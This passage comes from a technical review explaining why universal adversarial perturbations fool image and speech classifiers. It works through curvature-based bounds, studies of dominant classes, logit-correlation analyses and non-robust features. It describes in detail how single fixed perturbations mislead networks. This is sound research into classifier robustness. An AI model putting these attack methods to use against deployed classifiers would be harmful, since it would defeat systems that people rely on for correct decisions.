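5. This holds for almost every input, so the average random $v$ succeeds on at least a share $1 - \delta$ of inputs. Some vector must do at least as well as the average.

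With $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.2$ and a perfect fit ($\xi = 0$), the bound is $\sqrt{271.8}/0.2$, or about 82. The usual estimate for random noise on an ImageNet photograph is $\sqrt{d}$, roughly 390. Comparing the two understates the advantage of the subspace, because only the 82 includes a constant factor for the 80% success rate. Setting $m = d$ in the same formula gives about 3,200 for random noise, 39 times the bound for the subspace.

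The theorem applies exactly to a linear classifier with $L$ classes, because the normals to its decision boundaries are differences between weight vectors, which span at most $L - 1$ dimensions. With ten classes, the bound is about 25.

This explanation fits deep networks less well. A universal perturbation must be one fixed vector, which is a harder requirement than succeeding with either $v$ or $-v$. The boundary also has to behave as if it were flat over the full length of $v$, which, with the numbers above, is 82 times the distance between the image and the boundary.

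Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also acknowledged that the normals of a deep network typically need more dimensions than there are classes. At $m = 1{,}000$ the bound is already 261. They called the flat model a partial explanation and then examined the shape of the boundary.

### A theorem for curved boundaries

In the 2017 analysis, a boundary has positive curvature when it bends around the input. A sideways step can then cross the boundary even if the step has no component along the normal. Similarly, someone walking parallel to a straight wall never reaches it, but if the wall curves around them, they run into it whichever way they walk.

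The curved model needs second derivatives. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the two classes' logits at the boundary point nearest to $x$, and let $\alpha$ be the length of that difference's gradient there. Writing $r$ for $r(x)$, the model assumes that the label of $x + v$ differs from that of $x$ whenever

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}(v - r)^\top H\,(v - r) + r^\top(v - r) \geq 0$$

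With no curvature the first term vanishes and the condition becomes $r \cdot v \geq 1$, which is the flat boundary again. (The main text of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof uses it as given here.)

The theorem also assumes that the inputs share a subspace $S$ of $m$ dimensions in which the boundary curves around almost all of them. More exactly, for almost every $x$ and for a share $1 - \beta$ of the directions in $S$, the first term is at least $\kappa\|v - r\|_2^2$, with the same positive $\kappa$ throughout. A larger $\kappa$ means a tighter curve. There is then a single vector $v$, with a fixed sign, such that

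$$\|v\|_2 \leq \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

and adding $v$ changes the label of at least a share $1 - \delta - \beta$ of inputs.

The proof again draws a random vector from $S$, this time $v = \rho u$ with $u$ of length 1. Replacing the first term by its lower bound and multiplying out, the label changes if

$$\kappa\rho^2 + \kappa - 1 + \rho(1 - 2\kappa)\,(u \cdot r) \geq 0$$

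The term $\kappa\rho^2$ is the gain from curvature. It is always positive and grows with the square of the step. The last term depends on chance, because $u$ may point slightly towards the nearest boundary point or slightly away from it. In $m$ dimensions, $u \cdot r$ is rarely far from zero. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ it is above $-C/\sqrt{m}$, where $C = \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$. The last term can then subtract at most $C\rho/\sqrt{m}$, so it is enough that

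$$\kappa\rho^2 \geq 1 + \frac{C\rho}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Solving this quadratic for $\rho$ gives a value no larger than the bound, and averaging over inputs completes the argument as before.

The step that bounds the chance term needs $|1 - 2\kappa| \leq 1$, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1. The theorem is stated for any positive $\kappa$, but its other assumptions rule out values of 1 or more. With such a value, the inequality would already hold at $v = 0$, and an unperturbed image would have a different label from itself.

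The number of dimensions has opposite effects in the two theorems, as these bounds for $\delta = 0.2$ show:

| Dimensions of the subspace ($m$) | Flat boundary, $\xi = 0$ | Curved boundary, $\kappa = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 78 |
| 100 | 82 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 261 | 17 |

Near a flat boundary, the perturbation has to line up with the normal, and a random vector does this less well as the number of dimensions grows. Near a curved boundary, the perturbation crosses by moving sideways, at right angles to the normal. Any component along the normal hinders this, and extra dimensions make that component smaller. The curvature can be slight. At $\kappa = 0.01$, the boundary bends on a scale roughly 100 times the distance to the image, and the bound for $m = 100$ is still well below the flat one. But at $\kappa = 0.001$ the bound is about 246, and the theorem for curved boundaries is less useful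 than the one for flat boundaries.

### Random vectors from a curved subspace

If a network has such a subspace, the proof suggests that random vectors from it should work as universal perturbations with no further optimisation, which an experiment can test.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. They took 100 training images, found the nearest boundary point for each, and computed the Hessian there, keeping only its effect along the boundary. They averaged the 100 matrices and took the leading eigenvectors, the directions in which the boundary curves most strongly on average. When they kept few enough of these directions, the average curvature in their span was clearly positive on 1,000 validation images.

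They then drew random vectors from this subspace and scaled them to one-fifth of the norm at which ordinary random noise fools LeNet on most images. These vectors fooled it on nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the span of the boundary normals, which the flat model predicts should work, did not reach this rate.

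The sign of the perturbation may account for much of that difference. With two classes and a flat boundary, at most one of $x + v$ and $x - v$ can be on the far side, so a vector with a random sign cannot fool the classifier on more than half the inputs on average. If the boundary curves around the input, both points can be on the far side. The limit of one half is not strict for CIFAR-10, because its ten classes give a perturbation other boundaries to cross. Still, a rate of 85% from vectors with random signs is what we would expect from shared positive curvature.

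The experiment also explains why universal perturbations vary so much. The random vectors from the curved subspace were nearly perpendicular to one another, much like the five that the 2016 algorithm had produced from shuffled base sets. If almost any vector in the subspace works as a universal perturbation, an algorithm is unlikely to find the same one twice.

As a further check, the team plotted slices through the decision boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet, each containing the normal to the boundary and one other direction. The boundary was strongly curved when that other direction was a universal perturbation from the 2016 algorithm, and almost flat when it was random. The algorithm found these curved directions even though it was not designed to look for curvature.

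The team's measurements establish less than the theorem assumes. It requires a minimum curvature $\kappa$ around almost every image, in most directions of the subspace, and a quadratic model that stays accurate over the whole length of the perturbation. The team measured average curvature close to the boundary point, which can be positive even if the boundary is flat or negatively curved around many individual images. The high fooling rate shows that the recipe works on LeNet, but not that it works for the reason given in the proof. The team tested larger networks only with slices, which do not give a fooling rate for random vectors from the curved subspace.

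### Curvature or distance?

In the 2017 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call curvature the governing factor in a classifier's robustness to universal perturbations. A later review co-written by two of them, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), is more cautious. It points out in a footnote that how easily an image can be misclassified depends on its distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. A flat boundary one unit away is easier to cross than a tightly curved one fifty units away. The review adds that in neural networks the strongly curved directions tend to be the ones in which an attack succeeds, but describes this as a correlation.

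The theorem is consistent with the footnote. It fixes the distance to the boundary along the normal at 1 and concerns the distance in other directions. For a given distance along the normal, positive curvature brings the boundary closer in those directions. Curvature matters because it affects distance, and a perturbation could also reach a nearby boundary without curvature.

Some evidence suggests that curvature plays a causal role. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, networks trained on adversarial examples have flatter boundaries, and penalising curvature during training gives comparable robustness. However, those results mostly concern input-specific perturbations, and a curvature penalty could also change the slopes of the logits.

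The meaning of curvature is also unclear for these networks. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is piecewise linear, so its boundary has zero curvature inside each piece and undefined curvature where pieces meet. Researchers estimate curvature by comparing gradients at nearby points, which in effect measures the curvature of a smoothed boundary. This is reasonable if the perturbation spans many pieces, but the estimate may depend on how far apart the points are.

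### The same directions carry the classification

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked what the network uses these curved directions for. They adapted the 2017 method to find separate directions for each class. For "frog", for example, they moved images of other classes to their boundary with "frog", averaged the Hessians there, and took the eigenvectors of the average. They then moved test images along one of these directions and recorded how the "frog" logit changed.

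The resulting curves had almost the same shape for every image. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, both adding and subtracting the strongest pattern raised the logit, whatever the image showed. A deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes became a frog. Changing the image mostly shifted the whole curve up or down. If $a$ is the image's component along the direction and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image, the logit is therefore approximately

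$$z_c(x) \approx g(a) + h(x_\perp)$$

Moving the image by a distance $s$ along the direction changes the logit by $g(a + s) - g(a)$, whatever the rest of the image contains. In a linear classifier, $g$ is a straight line, so the change is identical for every input. Here $g$ is a curve, so the change depends on $a$, but it will be similar for most images when $s$ is large compared with the usual differences in $a$. A universal perturbation can therefore work on these networks much as it does on a linear classifier, even though their responses are far from linear. Jetley and colleagues use the same link between a direction and a class to explain why so many inputs end up in one class.

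Reversing a pattern turns its light pixels dark and its dark pixels light. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry arises because ignoring this difference helps a network classify natural images. For example, a white bird and a black bird have opposite contrast against a blue sky, but the network should label both as birds.

The researchers next tested which directions the networks need for ordinary classification by projecting each image onto a chosen set of directions, discarding the rest and measuring accuracy. In many cases, a few strongly curved directions were enough for the networks to classify most of the images they could classify at all. The flattest directions contributed little until the set included nearly all of them. Training and test accuracy were close for the most curved directions, so the networks were not merely memorising the training images.

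Jetley and colleagues found that universal and input-specific perturbations were concentrated in the same subspaces. When they confined an input-specific attack to one subspace at a time, it could succeed with a small perturbation only in subspaces that were useful for classification. They therefore argue that the vulnerable directions are the features the networks rely on.

If so, removing these directions should reduce accuracy. The 2017 analysis had proposed suppressing the shared curved subspace to make classifiers more robust. Jetley and colleagues removed detail more simply, by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarging them again before the AlexNet network classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. The fooling rate of input-specific perturbations made for the original network also fell, from 100% to 41.65%, but making the perturbations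 ten times larger raised it to 88.30%. Even at that size, their norm was only about 1.5% of the average image's. Much of the apparent robustness arose because the perturbations had been designed for a network without the resizing step.

These experiments weaken the case for curvature as a separate cause. When Jetley and colleagues replaced the curved directions with the leading directions of input-specific perturbations, which are essentially boundary normals, they obtained the same pattern of classification accuracy. They also found that directions with strong curvature near an image have steep slopes over a wide interval around it. Curvature may therefore be a good way to find directions to which the logits are very sensitive. This does not contradict the LeNet result, in which curved directions did better than normals, because the LeNet experiment measured the fooling rate of random vectors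 rather than accuracy on projected images.

### Bounds without positive curvature

The 2017 theorems are hard to check on a real network because they refer to the nearest boundary point of every input. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) makes this criticism and derives bounds from quantities that can be computed at the inputs themselves. It considers a two-class classifier that assigns the positive class when a function $f(x)$ is above zero. The ratio $f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, which the paper calls the margin, estimates the distance to the boundary in the same way as DeepFool.

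Suppose that for all but a share $\delta$ of the positive inputs, the projection of the gradient onto a subspace $V$ keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its length. Suppose also that the gradient is at least $\beta$ long for all but a share $\gamma$ of them, and that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For perturbations in $V$ of length up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon \leq \alpha\beta/L$, they prove that

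$$\text{fooling rate} \geq \Pr\big[\text{margin} \leq \alpha\varepsilon/2\big] - \delta - \gamma$$

The attacker steps from $x$ against the part of the gradient that lies in $V$. If the function were linear, the step would reduce $f$ by at least $\alpha\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. The actual reduction may be smaller because the gradient can change along the way, but the limit on $\varepsilon$ keeps it to at least half that amount. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 4$, the attack moves inputs with margins of up to 1 across the boundary, except those in the two excluded shares.

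Curvature can spoil the attack here, whereas in the 2017 theorem it helped. It enters through $L$ as an error, so a flatter function gives a better guarantee. The two theorems are compatible because they describe different ways of reaching the boundary. Here the perturbation moves inputs down a slope that many of them share, while in the 2017 theorem it moves them sideways into a boundary that bends around them. Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a version for networks whose gradient stays nearly constant around each input, and they report that fully trained ReLU networks behave this way.

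A further result shows that a suitable subspace can be built from the gradients at many inputs, each scaled to length 1. It is spanned by the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. If those eigenvalues sum to $s$, then for any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{s}$ the share of inputs that fail the alignment condition is at most $(1-s)/(1-\alpha^2)$. With $s = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this bound is $0.1/0.75$, so at least about 87% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace. This supports computing universal directions from gradients. The one-step attack in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* uses a closely related matrix, but first averages each gradient over random noise around the sample.

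These bounds are less relevant to universal perturbations than they seem because of how Dohmatob and colleagues define the fooling rate. They count an input as fooled if any vector in $V$ of a permitted length moves it across the boundary, so the attacker may choose a different vector for each input. Even when $V$ has one dimension, the case they identify with universal perturbations, the attacker can choose the vector's sign and length for each input. The bound also covers only inputs in the positive class, which avoids the problem of pushing two classes in opposite directions.

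The experiments were small, using simulated data and a LeNet trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s. All the measured fooling rates were above the predicted minimum. The leading eigenvector of 1,000 gradient directions worked well on separate test data, and its eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. This is not very surprising with only two classes, because a linear two-class classifier has a single gradient direction.

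Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on gradients. If the inputs of one class are spread evenly through a bounded region, adding a short vector in a random direction moves nearly all of them outside that region. In high dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so a small shift leaves little overlap between the ball and its shifted copy. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a shift of one-tenth of the radius moves at least 97.9% of the points outside the ball.

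This cannot be why universal perturbations work on photographs, because it predicts that random noise would work as well. For a ball whose radius is the norm of an average ImageNet photograph, random noise with 4% of that norm would have a fooling rate of almost 100%, but the rate in the 2016 experiment was 10%.

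## Why do most inputs end up in the same class?

In practice, an untargeted perturbation sends most images to a few classes, or even one, although it only has to change their labels and could scatter them over hundreds of classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this in 2016 when they drew a graph for GoogLeNet with a point for each ImageNet label. An arrow ran from one label to another if their untargeted perturbation moved most images of the first class into the second. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most of the arrows pointed to the same label, which the team called dominant.

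The separate groups are not very surprising. More than half of a class's images can go to only one other class, so each label has at most one outgoing arrow, and graphs with this property usually split into several groups. It is more surprising that so many arrows point to the same label. If the destination for each of 1,000 classes were chosen at random, even the most common destination would typically receive only five or six arrows.

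Later attacks push an even larger share of images into one class. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) computed an untargeted perturbation that changed VGG-16's label for 97.4% of the ImageNet validation images. The network assigned 90.1% of all the perturbed images to "brain coral".

An explanation has to account for why most of the images end up in one class and why that class is brain coral.

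### Do dominant classes take up more space?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from most photographs.

Zhang and colleagues used random noise to test whether the brain coral class fills most of the space around ordinary photographs. If it did, most noisy images should be labeled brain coral. Random noise changed 42.7% of VGG-16's labels, but the network assigned only 50 of the 50,000 noisy images to brain coral. That is 0.1%, the share expected if all 1,000 classes were equally common.

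The dominant label also depended on the base set, the images used to compute the perturbation. A perturbation computed from images of a single class worked almost as well as one computed from all classes. Repeated runs with the same class mostly produced the same dominant label, while switching to a different class changed it. The network's decision regions are the same for every base set, so their size alone cannot determine the dominant label.

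Zhang and colleagues argue against a stronger claim than the 2016 paper made. They assume that region size is the only cause and that each class receives images in proportion to its size, though they acknowledge that the 2016 team never said this. Size could still be one of several things that make a class easy to reach.

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the hypothesis on a network that sorts one-second sound recordings, each a list of 16,000 numbers, into twelve classes: ten spoken commands, such as "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". They drew a million random inputs from the whole input space, and the network classified every one as silence. So the other eleven classes together very probably fill less than about three millionths of the space. Yet silence was never a dominant class in their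 attacks.

This is strong evidence against total volume as the cause, at least for this network. It is weaker evidence about the space near real speech, because volume includes every point equally, no matter how unlikely that point is as a recording. The noise test on VGG-16 stays closer to real inputs, but random noise almost never points in the unusual directions that universal perturbations rely on.

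### The image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, looked for the cause in the perturbation itself. They fed a network three inputs: an image $a$, a perturbation $b$ without any image, and the sum $c = a + b$. For an ImageNet network, each input produces a vector of 1,000 logits, which they called $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. They then used the Pearson correlation to measure how closely the logits of the sum follow those of each part:

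$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

The covariance and the standard deviations $\sigma$ are computed over the 1,000 classes. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of logits rise and fall together from class to class, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Multiplying all the logits by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the correlation. The part with the higher correlation has more influence on the network's response to the sum.

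A simple case helps in reading the numbers. Suppose the logits of the two parts are uncorrelated and simply add up, so that $L_c = L_a + L_b$. Then

$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\sigma_{L_a}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{L_a}^2 + \sigma_{L_b}^2}}, \qquad r(L_b, L_c) = \frac{\sigma_{L_b}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{L_a}^2 + \sigma_{L_b}^2}}$$

If the perturbation's logits vary three times as much as the image's, their correlations with the logits of the combined input are 0.95 for the perturbation and 0.32 for the image, and the squares of these correlations add up to 1. In a real network the sum of squares can be smaller, because the combined input can trigger responses that neither the image nor the perturbation triggers alone.

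The team first checked the measure on pairs of photographs. In one pair, the correlations with the sum were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the same label, "wood rabbit", as the photograph with the higher correlation. The squares of the correlations add up to 0.81, so roughly a fifth of the variation in the sum's logits came from the interaction of the two photographs. In 445 of 1,000 random pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation. The average correlations in those 445 cases were 0.74 and 0.27. In the other 555, the network gave the sum a new label, and the averages were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33.

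They then replaced the second photograph with noise or a perturbation, using VGG-19 and "sea lion" as the target class:

- **Random noise.** With a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the image's correlation with the sum was still 0.91. The noise had a low correlation.
- **A targeted universal perturbation.** The image's correlation dropped to nearly 0, and the perturbation's was much higher. The image now had the role that noise had before.
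- **An untargeted universal perturbation.** The perturbation again had the higher correlation, but by a smaller margin.
- **Input-specific perturbations.** The image had the higher correlation even though the network misclassified the sum. The perturbation did little on its own and worked only in combination with its image.

The team concluded from this that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images behave like noise to them. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) titled a workshop version of the work *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*.

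Part of this result follows from how the attack works, because a perturbation targeting "sea lion" succeeds only if that class has the highest logit for nearly every perturbed image. But success does not require the perturbation to produce a similar pattern across all 1,000 logits when it is given to the network without an image.

If images are noise to the perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it should matter little. Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet with three other collections of photographs. Averaged over eight target classes, the targeted success rate on VGG-16 was 75.0% with ImageNet, 75.1% with COCO, 74.7% with Pascal VOC and 73.4% with Places365, a collection of scenes. On VGG-19 the spread was larger, from 71.6% with ImageNet to 64.5% with Places365. Plain white images and random noise worked less well. The training images apparently need to have the structure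 of photographs, though what they show hardly matters.

### Dominance without a chosen target

A targeted perturbation carries features of its target class because the attacker optimises it for that class. It is less obvious why an untargeted perturbation should carry features of any one class. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used a loss that does not involve any class or label. They minimised the cosine similarity between the logits of the clean and perturbed images to make the two vectors as different as possible.

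The perturbation they obtained for VGG-16 behaved as if it had a target. When they fed it to the network without an image, the ranking of classes by logit almost matched the ranking averaged over all perturbed images. Most of the perturbation's top classes were also among the labels the network most often gave to perturbed images.

To find where in the network the perturbation has more influence than the image, the team averaged the activations in each channel of a layer and compared the responses to the image, the perturbation and their sum, using 100 images. In the first few layers, the response to the sum was closer to the response to the image. In most of the later layers, it was much closer to the response to the perturbation. This fits with the perturbation looking faint to a person, since it becomes strong only as the network processes it.

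The perturbation's influence on the final logits grew along with the fooling rate during the optimisation, although the loss did not directly reward it. When the team optimised for this influence directly, by maximising the similarity between the logits of the perturbation and those of the perturbed image, the fooling rate fell from 97.4% to 94.6% on VGG-16 and from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152. The perturbation's dominance over the logits therefore seems to be a by-product of changing as many labels as possible, and it isn't the best objective.

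The same images tend to resist different perturbations. Two perturbations from separate runs on VGG-16 failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 validation images, and 1,028 images were in both groups. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 34. The resistant images tend to have strong edges, high contrast or repetitive patterns. This suggests that the features of the image compete with those of the perturbation, and that the perturbation fails when the image's features are strong enough.

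Calling the image "noise" therefore understates its role. The resistant images show that an image's content can decide whether the attack works, and the single-class experiments show that the base set can decide which class becomes dominant. The near-equal results with different collections of photographs are consistent with this, because the attacker had already fixed the target class in those tests.

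### Speech commands with some classes barred

Vadillo and colleagues ran the most direct tests of what selects the dominant class. They computed ten perturbations using an audio version of the 2016 algorithm and a base set of 1,200 recordings. The average fooling rate was 37.9%. In nine of the ten runs, the network assigned most of the newly misclassified recordings to "left" or "unknown", or split most of them between the two. In the tenth, it assigned 92% to "up".

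The researchers then changed the algorithm so that it could no longer aim at "left" or accept a step that moved a recording into that class. "Unknown" became the most frequent wrong label in nine of ten new runs. When they barred both "left" and "unknown", the most frequent wrong label was "up" in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The average fooling rate fell only slightly, to 34.9% with one class barred and 33.8% with two.

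Some class became dominant every time, so the concentration does not depend on any particular class. Some classes do seem more likely to become dominant than others, with "left" and "unknown" the most likely. A dominant class also slightly limits the attack, because the perturbation raises the network's confidence on recordings already in that class and changes almost none of their labels. With twelve equally common classes, this prevents the attack from changing the labels of up to a twelfth of the inputs, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the effect is negligible.

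To explain the order of preference, the team had the network classify the perturbation alone, and it usually chose the dominant class with high confidence. During the algorithm's first pass, this confidence had an average correlation of 0.91 with the share of misclassified recordings that went to the dominant class, and 0.79 with the fooling rate. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that rise during the same optimisation will be correlated.

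The reverse experiment is more convincing. Vadillo and colleagues chose a class $t$ and optimised a perturbation so that the network would recognise the perturbation by itself as that class:

$$\max_{v}\ p_t(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_2 \leq 0.1$$

This problem includes no recordings, but the resulting perturbations misled the network on real ones. When a perturbation fooled the network, the network chose the team's target class 83% to 96% of the time, depending on the target. The perturbations for "left" and "unknown" had the highest average fooling rates, 32.6% and 30.3%. "Up", which became dominant when the team barred those two, came third with 25.5%, and "yes" had the lowest rate, 16.9%. The ranking did not fully predict which classes would become dominant, since "stop" came fourth with 25.1% but never did.

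The team concluded that the network is more sensitive to the features of some classes than to those of others, and that the classes whose features it is most sensitive to become dominant. This explanation doesn't depend on the size of a class's region.

### Boundary normals that lead to the same class

The geometric explanation starts from the low-dimensional subspace of decision-boundary normals found in 2016. Vadillo and colleagues asked whether the normal directions that many recordings share also lead to the dominant classes.

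They computed an input-specific perturbation for each of many recordings and used the singular value decomposition to look for shared directions. They found none in the raw waveforms, because the singular values fell off about as slowly as for random noise. They then converted the recordings into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of how a sound's frequencies change over time, which this network computes before its first layer. The singular values fell off quickly in that form.

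However, they also fell off quickly for random waveform noise after the same conversion, so the fast decline alone is not evidence about the decision boundaries. The directions themselves did differ, as random vectors from the span of the first 100 adversarial directions fooled the network on about 48% of recordings, compared with 17% for vectors of the same length from the corresponding noise directions.

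The team next used each singular vector alone as a perturbation. For 62% of the first 50 adversarial directions, the network assigned more than 80% of the recordings it misclassified to "left" or "unknown". Only 2% of the directions obtained from random noise led it to assign more than 70% to those two classes. The shared normals therefore point mainly to the dominant classes.

The feature and geometric explanations are compatible, and the formula for the normal shows how they fit together. At the boundary between an input's own class $c$ and another class $t$, the normal points along

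$$\nabla z_t - \nabla z_c$$

If the gradient $\nabla z_t$ is similar for many inputs, the normals towards $t$ have a common part, which is the geometric finding. Moving along that common part raises the logit of $t$ for almost any input, so the network responds to the perturbation as it would to a feature of $t$. When an algorithm combines pushes for inputs from many classes, the $\nabla z_c$ terms differ and partly cancel, while the common $\nabla z_t$ remains. Pushes towards one shared class therefore cancel less than pushes towards many different classes. In a linear classifier, a perturbation shifts the logits in the same way for every input, so as it grows, all inputs would eventually be assigned to the class whose logit rises most.

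This also gives a plausible reason why the dominant class can change with the base set, since the gradients of a deep network differ from image to image. Vadillo and colleagues left uniting the two explanations to future work and did not examine curvature, which the 2017 theorem relies on. Jetley and colleagues found a link between strongly curved directions and particular classes, which suggests that curvature would fit into the same account.

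The two sets of experiments still provide separate evidence. Optimising perturbations without recordings doesn't use the decision boundaries near real speech, so the success of these perturbations directly supports the feature explanation. The singular vectors are computed only from those boundaries and were not optimised to resemble any class.

### What does a targeted perturbation contain?

Park and colleagues examined the features in a universal perturbation more closely. They used targeted perturbations so they would know which class to look for. They expected untargeted ones to be similar because those also tend to send most inputs to one class. Their main experiments used a ResNet-18 and the ten broad ImageNet classes described earlier.

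Researchers cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each perturbation, added each patch alone to test images and measured how often the network chose the target class. The most successful patches looked most like the target to a person, such as one resembling a bird's head. For perturbations with an $\ell_2$ limit, they first scaled all patches to the same norm, because otherwise a patch might succeed merely by being stronger.

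In perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the team replaced weak patches with blanks or with copies of the strongest ones, and both changes lowered the success rate. The weak patches must therefore help in combination with the rest, which testing them one by one does not reveal.

Universal perturbations also continue to work to some extent after an attacker shifts them sideways or up and down. An input-specific perturbation drops to a success rate of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, when it moves more than eight pixels relative to its image. Park and colleagues give a short argument for the difference:

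1. Let $T$ be a shift of the whole picture. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so a universal perturbation $v$ should work on $T(x)$ as well as on $x$.
2. Suppose the network gives roughly the same answer when the whole picture moves. It will then treat $T(x) + v$ much like $x + T^{-1}(v)$, which is the same picture shifted back.
3. The shifted perturbation $T^{-1}(v)$ should therefore work on $x$, and because $x$ was arbitrary, it should work on most images.

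An input-specific perturbation fails at the first step, since it has to work only on $x$ and not on $T(x)$.

The result casts doubt on the apparent variety of universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had called their five GoogLeNet perturbations diverse because they were nearly perpendicular to one another. But a detailed pattern can be nearly perpendicular to a shifted copy of itself, even though both contain the same features. Park and colleagues found that perturbations computed for the same target from different starting points looked alike. When the researchers added a penalty for similarity, the patterns mostly changed position. They obtained real variety only with a network trained to distinguish 60 narrower classes, where different kinds of bird gave different patterns, including the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich.

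### Meaningful to people, less useful to a network

A network learns more about birds from a perturbation that looks like static than from one that resembles a bird. The explanation depends on the idea of a non-robust feature, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took from earlier work and developed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

A feature here is any function $f$ that computes a number from an input. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

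$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \, f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\|_p \leq \varepsilon} y \, f(x + r)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network tell classes apart, but a change too small to notice can alter it. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, and such a change can add the texture to a photograph of a dog. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks learn such features.

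The test is the relabelling experiment described earlier, in which a network trained on input-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary images and one trained on universal perturbations reached 23.2%. Park and colleagues found a similar gap under an $\ell_\infty$ limit (78.7% and 26.5%) and on CIFAR-10 (64.3% and 23.3%). These are their full results for base sets of different sizes:

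| Images in the base set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The decline is uneven, with an early drop at two images and a steeper one after eight. The team used fixed training settings for this series, whereas the 23.2% was the best result from several settings. This difference may explain the slightly lower final figure.

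A perturbation that must work on two images seems to use different features from one that needs to work on only one. The early drop cannot be explained by two images sharing the permitted size, which would leave each with a weaker perturbation. Park and colleagues tested this by halving the size of the input-specific perturbations, and accuracy rose slightly, to 76.6%.

A universal perturbation can look meaningful to a person yet be of little use for training a new network. A person can recognise a bird from one clear pattern, such as the outline of a head, but a network that must recognise thousands of ordinary birds needs many cues that remain informative when the pose, species or background changes. If every universal perturbation for "bird" repeats much the same head, the new network can learn that pattern without learning the cues it needs to recognise other birds. Training on a larger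 number of distinct universal perturbations raised accuracy only marginally, presumably because they contained similar features.

The 23.2% is low enough that universal perturbations might not use non-robust features at all. An ordinary ResNet-18 whose hidden layers keep their random starting weights reaches over 30%. The small signal could also come from robust features, because a faint bird shape might slightly strengthen the cues a person uses. To test this, the team assigned labels in a fixed rotation, so that the robust features of each original image pointed to the wrong class. The new network still reached up to 19% under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which suggests that robust features cannot account for the whole signal.

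They also amplified a "bird" perturbation and showed it to a network trained to resist adversarial examples. The perturbation had no effect on this network at any strength, while the ordinary network responded more as the strength increased. The bird-like shape people see is evidently not enough for a robust network to recognise a bird. Park and colleagues suggest that some non-robust features are faint versions of cues people also understand. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly proposes that non-robust features may respond to small but informative parts of an object, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

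Other researchers doubt that non-robust features explain every attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful, because a network should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Park and colleagues' results are compatible with a mixture of the two. Universal perturbations carry some signal that helps on ordinary images, but a pattern could also mislead one network very effectively even if another network could learn almost nothing from it.

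## Do universal perturbations push inputs into low-density regions?

The explanations so far concern the directions in which a network is sensitive. Another possible explanation is that perturbations move ordinary images into a low-density region, where the classifier had little or no training data and its labels are unreliable. Researchers have tested this idea on input-specific perturbations, with mixed results, but it remains mostly a conjecture for universal ones.

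### What does "low density" mean?

People use the phrase "low-density region of the model" for at least three different things.

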